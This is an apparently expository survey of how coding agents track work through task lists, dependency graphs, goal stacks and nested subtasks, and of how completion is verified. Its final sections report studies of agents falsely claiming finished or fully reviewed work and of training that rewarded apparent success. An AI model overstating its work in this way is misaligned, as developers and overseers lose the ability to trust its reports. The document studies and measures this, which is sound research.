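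### Dependencies and ready items

Anthropic's agents can pick any unfinished feature, but many jobs have steps that depend on one another. For example, an agent must find the request handler before it can add a limiter to it. A numbered list preserves this order by putting every step in sequence, which is stricter than necessary because the agent could write the tests before, during or after its work on the limiter.

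A dependency graph records only the constraints that matter. Each item has a list of the items that block it, and the item is ready when it is pending and every item on that list is completed. Here is the rate-limiting job as a graph of five items, with invented durations:

| Item | Blocked by | Minutes |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Find the request handler | none | 5 |
| 2. Write the limiter | 1 | 20 |
| 3. Write the tests | 1 | 10 |
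| 4. Run the tests | 2, 3 | 5 |
| 5. Document it | 2 | 10 |

At the start, only item 1 is ready. When it is complete, items 2 and 3 become ready, and two agents can work on them in parallel. The tests are finished at minute 15, but no new item becomes ready, because item 4 also needs the limiter and item 5 doesn't depend on the tests. The limiter is finished at minute 25, and items 4 and 5 can then run in parallel. The job ends at minute 35.

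A single agent would need 50 minutes, the sum of all the durations. A third agent wouldn't help, because items 1, 2 and 5 must be done in order and together take 35 minutes. In practice, two agents would save less than 15 minutes, since each has to read the relevant code.

A program can find the ready items, but it can't tell whether the model linked them correctly. If the model leaves out the link between items 2 and 5, a second agent may document a limiter that doesn't exist yet. If the model adds an unnecessary link, an agent waits for no reason. Two items that block each other will never become ready, though a program can detect such a loop when the model creates it. Deleting an item can also leave the items that depend on it blocked forever, unless the program removes its links too.

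Beads, an issue tracker that the programmer Steve Yegge released for coding agents in October 2025, is built around such a graph. Issue trackers are databases of bugs and planned work, and human teams have long used them. In Beads, an agent runs one command to get the issues that have no open blockers, so it doesn't have to read the full list and work out the order itself. If it finds a new bug while working on an issue, it can record the bug as a linked issue and continue with its current work.

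Yegge argues for Beads on the grounds that agents need a single, current record. CircleCI quotes him as saying of agents that "All they know is what's on disk", and that competing or obsolete documents confuse them. The same reasoning applies against leaving many Markdown plans in a project, since an agent starting a new session may be unable to tell which plans still apply.

Claude Code adopted a similar design in January 2026. According to Ahmed's *Claude Code Tasks*, version 2.1.16, released on January 22, moved the list from the session's memory to files in the user's home directory. CircleCI describes the feature, called Tasks, as building on Beads. A new session still starts with its own empty list unless the developer uses a setting to give several sessions the same list name. A resumed session keeps its old list.

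Each item has its own file. The captain-hook library reads these files, and its documentation, *tasks*, lists their fields as an ID, a subject, a description, a status, an owner, the items that block this one and the items it blocks. The library takes the current state from the files rather than from the session's transcript because the transcript misses changes made by subagents, teammates or resumed sessions.

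### From Magentic-One's ledgers to agent teams

Before agents shared editable lists, a single coordinating agent usually kept the record for all of them. In Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2024, an orchestrator directs four other agents, one each for browsing the web, reading files, writing code and running it.

The orchestrator keeps two ledgers. The task ledger contains the facts in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a plan. In the progress ledger, the orchestrator answers five questions at every step: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. If the team stalls for several steps, the orchestrator revises the facts and the plan in the task ledger and starts again.

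The plan is ordinary text and its steps have no statuses, so neither ledger is a task list in the usual sense. Only the orchestrator writes to the ledgers, and only one agent acts at a time, so two agents can't take the same step. The drawback is that nothing happens in parallel and every decision goes through one model. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, Magentic-One's performance fell by 31 percent when Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that had no ledgers. That change also removed the planning and the checks for loops, so the result doesn't show how much the written record itself helped.

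Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams in which a lead agent creates the items and starts several teammates, each with its own context window. The lead can assign an item to a teammate, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next item that is ready and has no owner. When a teammate completes an item, Claude Code automatically unblocks the items that depended on it.

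In the five-item example, the lead might take the job of finding the handler and leave items 2 and 3 for two teammates to claim. If the teammate writing the limiter decides to return a different error code, it can message the other directly. The list has no field for details that the two items must agree on, because it records only who has each item and whether it is done.

Agent teams are experimental and off by default. Anthropic warns that they use significantly more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session or subagents for sequential work, edits to the same file, or jobs with many dependencies. This limits the value of the dependency graph, because teams are most useful when few items block one another, and a graph with few links adds little information to a plain list.

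Some teams of agents lack the list tools, so they have no shared list and coordinate through messages. A developer who wants a team of newer models to work from one list may have to turn on both agent teams and the list tools.

### Stale entries, double claims and conflicting edits

An entry is stale when the project has changed but the list hasn't been updated to match. The simplest case is a forgotten update. If a teammate finishes the limiter but leaves item 2 marked as in progress, items 4 and 5 remain blocked, and the other agents may sit idle even though there is work to do. In a list for one agent, the same mistake would usually cause only a little confusion.

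An entry that was correct when written can also become wrong later. Suppose one session builds a search function, tests it and marks it as passing, and a session ten features later breaks it. The function stays marked as passing until an agent tests it again. Anthropic's check at the start of each session would catch a broken chat window, but it covers only basic functions and could easily miss the broken search. Rerunning all 200 checks would catch more regressions but take much longer.

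Where the list is stored affects whether reverting the code also reverts the list. If the feature list is in the same Git repository as the code and the agent commits both together, returning to an earlier commit also restores the earlier marks. Claude Code keeps its tasks outside the project, so if a developer undoes the limiter in Git, "Write the limiter" stays marked as completed.

Information recorded in more than one place goes stale more easily. The sample test file in Anthropic's prompting guide stores the status of each test and the totals for passing, failing and unstarted tests. When one test changes from failing to passing, the agent has to edit its status and two totals. A script that counted the entries would avoid the problem.

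Longer plans may go out of date without anyone correcting them. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap*, reports on a study of 85 plan files from public GitHub projects. Most of the files appeared in only one commit. Some agents may have updated their plans repeatedly before that commit, and others may have finished the job in one session. But if nobody edits a plan after the commit, it will no longer match the code once the code changes, and a later agent can still find and follow it.

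Two agents can claim the same item if they read the list at nearly the same moment. Suppose both see "Write the tests" as pending. The first writes its name as the owner, the second replaces that name with its own, and both start work. Claude Code prevents this with a file lock, which allows only one agent at a time to claim an item. The second agent has to wait, and by the time it can read the item, the first is already listed as the owner.

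Even with a lock, if an agent crashes after claiming an item such as running the tests, the item may stay marked as in progress with nobody working on it. Shared systems often handle this by making a claim expire unless its owner renews it regularly. The time limit has to be longer than the longest normal gap between renewals, such as during a slow test run, or a second agent will take over work that is still under way.

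Agents that share a list can overwrite each other's changes. Suppose two agents each read all five items from the same JSON file. The first marks the limiter completed and saves the file. The second, working from its older copy, marks the tests completed and saves the whole file, which returns the limiter to "in progress". Claude Code avoids this error by storing each item in a separate file, so the two agents write to different files.

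Agents that work on separate copies of a project can give different items the same number, for example when two agents each add a sixth item to their own copy of the list. Beads avoids such collisions by giving issues random-looking IDs instead of numbering them in order.

The code is harder to protect than the list. Two agents with different items may still need to edit the same request handler, and neither the lock nor the dependency graph prevents one from overwriting the other's changes. Wilson recommends Git worktrees, which give each agent its own working copy of the project. Git then reports overlapping changes when someone combines the copies. Git won't report a conflict if one agent changes the limiter to count requests per user while another, in a different file, writes tests that count them per network address. Both items would be completed, and the error would appear only when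 an agent ran the tests.

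## Goal stacks in classical planners and in language-model agents

Suppose the rate-limiting agent has to start a local server before it can run its tests. A task list can include "Start the server", but the item's position doesn't show that the server is needed only for the tests. A goal stack records this relation by placing each subgoal above the goal it serves. The stack is last-in, first-out, so the program works on the top goal and returns to the one below when the top one is met. Planners used goal stacks decades before language models existed, and several recent agents use parts of the design.

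### The STRIPS goal stack

In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute while they were still implementing it. The planner's world model is a set of logical statements, such as "block C is on block A". Each action has preconditions, an add list of statements that become true, and a delete list of statements that may no longer be true. All other statements carry over unchanged, so the planner doesn't have to prove after every move that the other objects are still in place.

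STRIPS looks for a difference between its world model and the goal, then chooses an action that would reduce it. If the action's preconditions don't hold yet, STRIPS first solves the subproblem of achieving them. It then applies the action and reconsiders the original goal.

STRIPS searched a tree of possible world models, but textbooks often present a simpler version that uses a single stack. The planner starts with the whole goal on the stack and repeats the step that fits the top entry until the stack is empty:

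1. If the entry is a goal that already holds, remove it.
2. If it is a compound goal that doesn't hold, leave it in place and put its parts above it as separate goals.
3. If it is a single goal that doesn't hold, replace it with an action that would achieve it, and put the action's preconditions above the action.
4. If it is an action, apply it to the world model, remove it from the stack and add it to the plan. The planner has just checked its preconditions, which were directly above it.

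Suppose blocks A and B are on a table, C is on top of A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on it. It works on "A on B" first:

| Top of the stack | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| A on B and B on C | Puts "A on B" and "B on C" above it, with "A on B" on top |
| A on B | Replaces it with "Move A onto B" and adds "A and B are clear" |
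| A and B are clear | Splits it, because C is on A |
| A is clear | Replaces it with "Move C to the table" and adds "C is clear" |
| C is clear | Removes it, because it holds |
| Move C to the table | Applies it, so all three blocks are on the table |
| B is clear | Removes it, because it holds |
| A and B are clear | Removes it, because both parts now hold |
| Move A onto B | Applies it, so A is on B |

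### The Sussman anomaly

The next entry is "B on C", but the planner can't move B while A is on top of it, so it moves A back to the table, undoing the subgoal it just achieved, and then moves B onto C. The original compound goal is now back on top of the stack and doesn't hold, so the planner splits it again and moves A onto B. The finished plan has five moves, although three are enough: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

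Starting with "B on C" is worse, because the planner puts B on C while C is still on A, then has to take both off to free A. If it always moves obstructing blocks to the table, it needs seven moves.

This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. The shortest plan starts on "A on B" by clearing A, switches to "B on C", and then returns to "A on B". A strict stack doesn't allow this switch, because the planner must finish one subgoal before starting the next. Later planners could interleave steps from different subgoals. Some fixed the order of two steps only where it mattered, as a dependency graph does for the items in a task list.

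The stack planner still ends with the right tower, because the compound goal stays on the stack until the planner tests it again. Without that entry, the planner would have stopped with A on the table, having achieved each subgoal at some point but not both at once. An ordinary task list has no such entry, which is one reason its items can stay marked complete after their results have been undone.

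### Intention stacks in AgentSpeak

STRIPS builds its plan before the robot moves. AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, uses stacks while the agent is acting. The programmer writes a library of plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition for using it, and a body of actions and subgoals. A plan for the rate-limiting job might be:

```
+!add_rate_limiting(Service) : web_service(Service) <-
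    !find_handler(Service, File);
    !write_limiter(File);
    !test_limiter(File);
    !document_limiter(File).
```

The first line means that the plan is for the goal of adding rate limiting and applies if the agent believes that the target is a web service. Each line of the body is a subgoal. When the agent reaches `!test_limiter(File)`, the interpreter chooses a plan for testing and places it above the current plan. If the testing plan needs a running server, a third plan goes on top:

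```
top      start_server         running
         test_limiter         waiting for start_server
bottom   add_rate_limiting    waiting for test_limiter
```

A stack of partly completed plans like this one is called an intention. When `start_server` reaches its last step, the interpreter removes it and `test_limiter` continues from where it stopped. A finished plan can also pass values to the plan below it, as `find_handler` does by filling in the variable `File`, which the later subgoals use. An agent with several goals can have several intentions and alternate between them, so its jobs can overlap even though the work within each stack is strictly nested.

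In the original language, a subgoal counts as finished when its plan reaches the end, whether or not the intended result is true. The language also has no built-in rule for trying another plan after a failure. Later languages added retries and declarative goals, which the program can test.

A stack can also handle interruptions. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), the agent places a new goal on top of the stack unless an identical goal is already there. It switches to the new goal, leaves the old one deferred below it, and resumes the old one later. The new goal doesn't have to help achieve the old one. A coding agent built this way could fix an urgent bug that the developer reports halfway through the job and then return to the limiter.

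### ADaPT and HiAgent

Language-model agents need no library of prewritten plans, because the model can write the subgoals itself. In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), an agent splits a task only after failing at it. An executor model attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner model writes a short plan, typically of three to five steps. The planner joins the steps with AND if all of them are necessary, or with OR if any one will do, as when the agent looks for a mug on the countertop or in the cabinet. The program then applies the same procedure to each step, down to a maximum depth.

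With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 52 percent of tasks in TextCraft, a crafting game that Prasad and colleagues built for the study. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result, completed 19 percent. ReAct completed 15 percent when given several attempts, so extra attempts don't explain ADaPT's lead. TextCraft's recipes are nested by design, which favours a recursive method, but ADaPT also did better in a simulated online shop, where it completed 44 percent of tasks and ReAct completed 32 percent.

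*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses subgoals to shorten the model's input. The model names a subgoal before it acts, and its input includes every step it takes toward that subgoal. When the model decides the subgoal is met, the scaffold replaces those steps with a one-line summary. The model can call a function to bring back the full record, for example to find out why something failed. Only one subgoal is open at a time, so HiAgent has a sequence of subgoals rather than a true stack.

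With HiAgent, GPT-4 Turbo's average success rate across five sets of tasks, including stacking blocks and changing a tyre, rose from 21 to 42 percent, and its input was 35 percent shorter. HiAgent scored 20 points higher than a version that set subgoals but left all the old steps in the input. Much of the benefit therefore came from hiding finished work.

That benefit is less certain with newer models. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran HiAgent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a million-token context window. Adding HiAgent raised the model's success rate from 78.4 to 85.1 percent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. But it lowered average progress from 66.9 to 56.7 percent on ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, and made no difference on a third benchmark. The tests measured learning from one task to the next, whereas HiAgent manages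 memory within a single task, so this isn't a clean replication.

### Recursive planning in ReCAP

*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines nested task lists with repetition of the plan. The model writes a full list of subtasks and attempts only the first. If that subtask is a basic action, the environment carries it out; otherwise, the model writes a list for it and starts on the first entry. When a subtask ends, the scaffold puts the parent task's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks back at the end of the input, and the model revises them.

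In ReCAP, all goal levels share one conversation, and the scaffold drops the oldest messages. Repeating the plan keeps the parent goal in the conversation after the scaffold drops the original copy. Manus rewrites its to-do file for a similar reason, but ReCAP repeats the part of the plan that the agent is returning to.

| Benchmark | ReCAP | ReAct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robotouille, actions finish at once | 70.0% | 38.0% |
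| Robotouille, some actions take time | 53.0% | 24.0% |
| ALFWorld | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.8% | 39.6% |

Robotouille is a simulated kitchen in which a recipe can need more than 80 actions. ADaPT scored 40 percent on one version and 14 percent on the other. When another ingredient occupied the cutting board, the ReAct agent often repeated the same two moves indefinitely, while the ReCAP agent returned to the parent plan and cleared the board. ReCAP had no advantage on FEVER, where most claims need fewer than ten actions.

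The coding result is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues added ReCAP to one scaffold, SWE-agent, and compared it with the published score of another, mini-SWE-agent, so the five-point difference may not come from the recursive plan. The experiments used GPT-4.1 for coding and mainly GPT-4o for the rest, both well behind current models. Running the 134 ALFWorld tasks also cost more with ReCAP ($118) than with ReAct ($38).

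ReCAP stops splitting a task when it reaches a basic action, but a coding agent has no fixed set of basic actions, since it can write and run any code. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead matches subtasks to the available tools. Its agent searches a hierarchy of tools grouped by function and splits the task to follow that hierarchy. In the best case, this raised the success rate by 40 percentage points over the other methods tested.

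### Folding finished work in Context-Folding and Spine

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two tools for managing its context. The branch tool opens a separate working context for a subtask, and the return tool closes it and leaves only a short message in the main thread. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), this keeps the main thread near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000 in total.

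Models don't use these tools well without training. The untrained folding agent solved 49.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, while the same model solved 55.2 percent with its full history in a window ten times as large. After reinforcement learning, the folding agent reached 58.0 percent and the long-window agent 57.4. Sun and colleagues needed special penalties during training because, when rewarded only for success, the agent still did bulky work in the main thread or started the next job in the same branch after finishing a subtask, which amounts to leaving a finished goal on the stack.

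*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a deeper version of this design to Codex. The model opens a subtask, works on it, and closes it with a written result. It can open subtasks inside other subtasks, and one command closes a subtask and opens the next at the same level. Before each model call, the scaffold rebuilds the input, keeping the steps of open subtasks and replacing those of closed ones with their results. In one migration of a large code project, closing a subtask cut the input from 65,815 to 19,207 tokens.

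The main test was SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents make a series of dependent changes to real projects. The score combines how much new functionality works with how well the agent avoids breaking old functionality. All four agents below ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex:

| Agent | Score | Milestones resolved, of 98 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
| Codex with Context-Folding, untrained | 37.1% | 13 | $596 |
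| Codex with recursive subagents | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
| Codex with Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

Spine's five extra milestones out of 98 could be partly luck, but it also resolved more milestones than the unmodified scaffold with three other models, by two, two and six.

Xiang and colleagues then ran ablations on three of the seven projects, with three runs for each setting. Limiting the agent to one level of subtasks lowered the score by 5.6 to 7.8 points. In the second ablation, the scaffold still folded closed subtasks but no longer marked the open ones in the model's input. The score fell by a similar amount, and the average input grew by 64 to 97 percent. The model apparently lost track of its open subtasks and closed them late. This is good evidence that a model needs to see a nested structure to use it, at least when it has to close each level itself.

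### What returns to the parent goal

When a subgoal in a STRIPS stack finishes, its effects are in the world model. The planner can test the parent goal's conditions there, without a report from the subgoal or a record of its steps. In AgentSpeak, a subgoal can return named values, such as `File`, to its parent.

In most of the newer agents, a subtask returns text written by the model to its parent goal, and this text can be wrong or incomplete. If the subtask "Write the limiter" returns only "limiter finished, tests pass", the agent can't tell whether the limiter counts requests per user or per network address, which the documentation needs to explain. It can look this up in the code, because the files on disk partly serve as a world model. But an approach that the agent tried and abandoned may leave no trace in the files, so a later subtask could repeat it.

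How much detail the agent loses depends on the design. ReCAP leaves a subtask's steps in the conversation until newer messages push them out. Context-Folding keeps only the returned message. HiAgent hides the steps but can retrieve them, and removing retrieval lowered its success rate by 10 points. *AgentFold* (2025) lets a web-browsing agent choose the level of detail afterwards. The agent can condense just its latest step or merge a whole chain of steps once a subtask is over, so it doesn't have to declare the subtask in advance.

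When a subgoal fails, a classical planner can go back to an earlier choice and try another action, because nothing has happened outside its world model. A coding agent has already edited files and run commands, so it has to continue from its current state or undo the changes itself. ADaPT splits the failed step into smaller ones. ReCAP's scaffold gives the model hints about why an action was invalid and prompts it to repair the remaining subtasks.

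A subgoal may also never end. *MM-ContextFold* (2026) limits the number of steps in each branch of an agent that searches through images. If a branch reaches the limit, it has to summarise its partial findings and close, and the main thread can then reassign the remaining work.

Zeng and colleagues' agent comes closest to using a classical stack. Each entry has a purpose and conditions for closing it as a success or a failure. Before each step the main agent takes, a second model compares the top entries with the evidence so far and closes those whose conditions are met. STRIPS tests its conditions by logical proof, whereas this second model judges them by reading the conversation.

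### Why most coding agents use flat lists

The lists in Codex and Claude Code have no parent and child items, though Claude Code can record that one item blocks another. The simplest explanation is that nesting gives the model more to keep track of. Sun and colleagues prohibited branches within branches to keep the structure clear. Mistakes also do more damage in a stack. Failing to update a flat list leaves one label wrong, but if the model doesn't close a subtask in a scaffold that folds finished work, the steps that follow go under the wrong goal, and the scaffold later replaces them with a summary of a different job.

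Nesting also conflicts with the rule that only one item may be in progress. While the agent starts the server for its tests, both "Start the server" and "Test it" are in progress. In a flat list, the model can leave "Test it" active and start the server without adding an item for it. If that takes only two or three tool calls, the recent messages are enough for the model to resume testing.

A flat list also lets the agent switch between items. If the tests show that the request handler needs another change, the agent can make it and return to testing without closing any item. A list for the three-block problem could contain just the three moves in the right order.

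The weakness of a flat list is that the model has to foresee the steps or add them later. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) compares written plans with a scripted bot that adds subgoals to a stack as it discovers the need for them. In one mission, the agent has to pick up a grey ball and then go to the ball in front of it. The second instruction is impossible unless the agent first puts the grey ball down, because otherwise there is no ball in front of it. The bot adds the missing step automatically, but a model that writes its whole plan in advance has to anticipate it. Coding agents have less of this problem because they can revise their lists during the run.

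Some of the benefits of folding are available without nesting. *OneDayAgent* (2026) uses a flat, ordered list in which each subtask starts with the accumulated state of the job but not the full record of earlier steps. For a job with four items, such as the rate limiter, this probably gives most of the benefit. Spine's ablations suggest that flat structures are a bigger disadvantage on large projects, where one item can contain hours of work.

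### Subagents as calls on a stack

An agent with a flat list can still nest its work by delegating an item to a subagent. Delegation resembles a function call. The calling code pauses while the function works on its inputs with its own variables, then continues with the returned value. The computer tracks these paused calls on a stack. Similarly, the main agent can have a subagent find the request handler, wait, and continue when it receives a file name. The files that the subagent opened never enter the main agent's context.

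*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that this isolation also hides the main agent's context from the subagent. The main agent therefore has to pass on everything relevant, and the same information often takes up space in several context windows. If the developer asked for per-user limits and the main agent leaves this out, the subagent has to work without that requirement.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) follows the comparison with function calls closely. In its framework, JAZ, an agent whose context window is full can hand the rest of the job to a subagent. It passes the conversation by reference, so the subagent can look up the original text instead of relying on a summary. This is equivalent to a tail call in programming, where the caller has nothing left to do and so leaves no unfinished work on the stack. JAZ was tested on simulated episodes of 7,000 to 8,000 interactions,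 far more than one window can hold.

Subagents are an inefficient way to nest sequential work. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the agent made 32,650 model requests with recursive subagents and 8,792 with Spine, and the scores were almost the same. In one milestone, the parent agent tried 14 times to create a subagent and made 12 calls just to wait for results. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to delegate recursively, which might reduce this waste.

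The comparison with a stack also has limits. A main agent can start several subagents before any of them returns, which makes the structure a tree. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* reports that this parallel work is the more common use in Claude Code and Codex. Subagents also share the project's files with their parent. If a subagent edits the request handler, the main agent resumes with the old version still in its context and may base its next change on code that no longer exists.

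## Deciding when an item is done and when the agent may stop

Unlike a STRIPS planner, a task list has no world model to check its items against, so the status of "Test it" is only as reliable as whoever sets it. The status also affects when the run ends, because a scaffold that restarts the agent while items are open will let it stop once they are all marked done, even if the work is unfinished.

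### Four ways to complete an item

In most coding agents, the model doing the work also marks its own items completed. This takes almost no extra computation, and the model already has its recent actions in context. But it may mark "Test it" completed when it has written the tests but not run them, or when it has changed the limiter since it last ran them.

A scaffold can instead require evidence that an item is done. Claude Code supports hooks, which are usually commands that it runs at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one that runs whenever an agent tries to mark an item completed. In the sample script, this hook runs the project's tests, and if they fail, the item stays open and the model receives an error message.

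Passing tests can still be weak evidence that an item is done. If the limit is 100 requests a minute and the agent tests only that the service accepts the first 100, the tests will pass even if the limiter never refuses anything. The agent often writes both the limiter and its tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that Codex's tests, which used mocks (stand-ins for real components), passed while the real request failed.

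The sample hook can also be too strict. It runs the project's tests for every item, so if they were already failing when the job began, the agent couldn't close even an item like "Find the request handler". The script receives the item's text, so a developer could have it run the tests only when that text mentions testing. But the agent writes the text and could avoid the check by choosing other words.

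A separate evaluator, usually another model, can check things that no test covers, such as whether the documentation describes the limiter correctly. For "Test it", it could flag that no test sends a 101st request. But it can also approve inadequate work, or accept a statement that the tests passed as proof that they did.

A person can approve the item. The developer knows what the limiter is for and can send 101 requests to test it, but the agent may have to wait hours for an answer. A busy developer may also approve the item after only reading the agent's report.

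*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such approval would have been a mistake. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its setup routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had edited the code would have missed the failure.

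### How often agents report unfinished work as complete

Yang and colleagues also measured how common such reports are. They sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 that described work on a task, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported.

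That figure counts a report with one wrong technical explanation the same as a report of a fix that doesn't work, so it isn't the rate of false completion. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69 percent overstated the success of the work. Users probably notice a broken feature more easily than a misquoted log, so the share among all unfaithful claims may be lower. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

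Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested completion claims more directly. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, in which an agent must review a set of files. Each file is in effect an item, and an agent that claims to have reviewed everything marks them all completed. The files fit in every model's context window, and the prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

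A program checked the tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count that file as opened. A second model then compared the agent's report with this record. Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, or 55 percent of all runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had missed anything.

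The table gives the results for six of the models, with 100 runs each:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

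Grok-4.6 rarely made an outright false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap in its review, which would mislead a developer almost as much. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77 percent, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

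These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The benchmark doesn't cover the GPT-6 models. Neither study scored the statuses in a task list, so the error rate for individual items could differ.

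A likely cause is training that rewards the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

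A program that reads the record of the work can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier steps and looks for specific errors, such as overstating what a test covered. The detector scored 93 percent on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

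### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a design in which one agent judges another's work. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a description of the product. A generator builds the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks the database and APIs.

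Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree on what "done" will mean. One sprint in the first test had 27 criteria for a level editor alone. The evaluator then grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of what to fix.

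For the rate limiter, such a contract might require that the service accept 100 requests in a minute, refuse the next one, and accept requests again a minute later. The agent would then find it much harder to mark "Test it" completed after testing only the first requirement.

The first test was a program for making retro video games, built with Claude Opus 4.5. A single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game itself didn't respond to input. In the harness's version, the user could move a character and play, although the physics were rough and the character couldn't get past one wall.

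*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, describes one of the bugs the evaluator found. A rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag because the program never called the fill function. An agent that had just written that function could easily have marked the item completed.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, it would find a real problem, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments to disagree with and revising its prompt. According to Anthropic, tuning the evaluator was still far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even after this work, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

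Once Anthropic had dropped the sprints for Opus 4.6, the evaluator checked the application only after a full build. In a test that produced a music production program in about four hours for $124, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. But the evaluator reported in its first check that several central features were only for display, and in its second that the record button didn't capture any sound. A list with an item for each feature might well have looked complete at that point.

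Each test was run only once. In the game comparison, the harness added a planner, a more ambitious specification and over 20 times the budget as well as the evaluator. The specific bugs that the evaluator found and the generator had missed are therefore better evidence for the evaluator than the overall comparison. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. A rate limiter is probably too small to need one.

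### PARC's check after every task

An error in an early item can spoil every item that depends on it. Orimo, Kurata and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, illustrate this with a job of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success. If all of them have to succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a check caught and repaired half of the errors, each step would succeed 99.5 percent of the time, and the chance that all 100 steps succeed would rise to 0.995^100, or about 0.61. This assumes that errors are independent and that the check doesn't introduce new ones.

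PARC is a coding agent from the Japanese company Preferred Networks. A planner writes a sequence of tasks, and a person approves it before work starts. A separate worker carries out each task in its own context. After each task, PARC assesses the result from an independent context and moves to the next task only if it judges it good enough. If repeated corrections don't help, or a later task lacks something it needs, PARC halts the project so that the user can revise the plan.

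Orimo and colleagues tried PARC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five projects:

| Project | Tasks that PARC's checks improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium movement in a battery material | Reran simulations after finding the statistics unreliable | Energy barrier of 0.23 eV, against about 0.18 in the original study |
| Added elements in a metal alloy | Corrected the calculation of distances between atoms | Reproduced the main pattern, with two undetected errors |
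| Oxygen movement under an electric field | Adjusted settings after simulations failed | Failed in the analysis; people completed it |
| Predicting properties of polymers | Stopped a model from training on its test data | Slightly better than a strong public solution |
| Solving 398 puzzles like Rubik's Cube | Replaced a search method that never succeeded | 1,199,430 moves; the winning entry needed 53,770 |

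The alloy project involved 35 simulations that each took between 16 and 43 hours, so a check before starting them could save days. But the assessment missed two departures from the instructions. In one, the agent never implemented a rule for where to place an atom when all the nearest positions were full. Such errors are hard to see in the results because the simulation still runs and produces plausible numbers.

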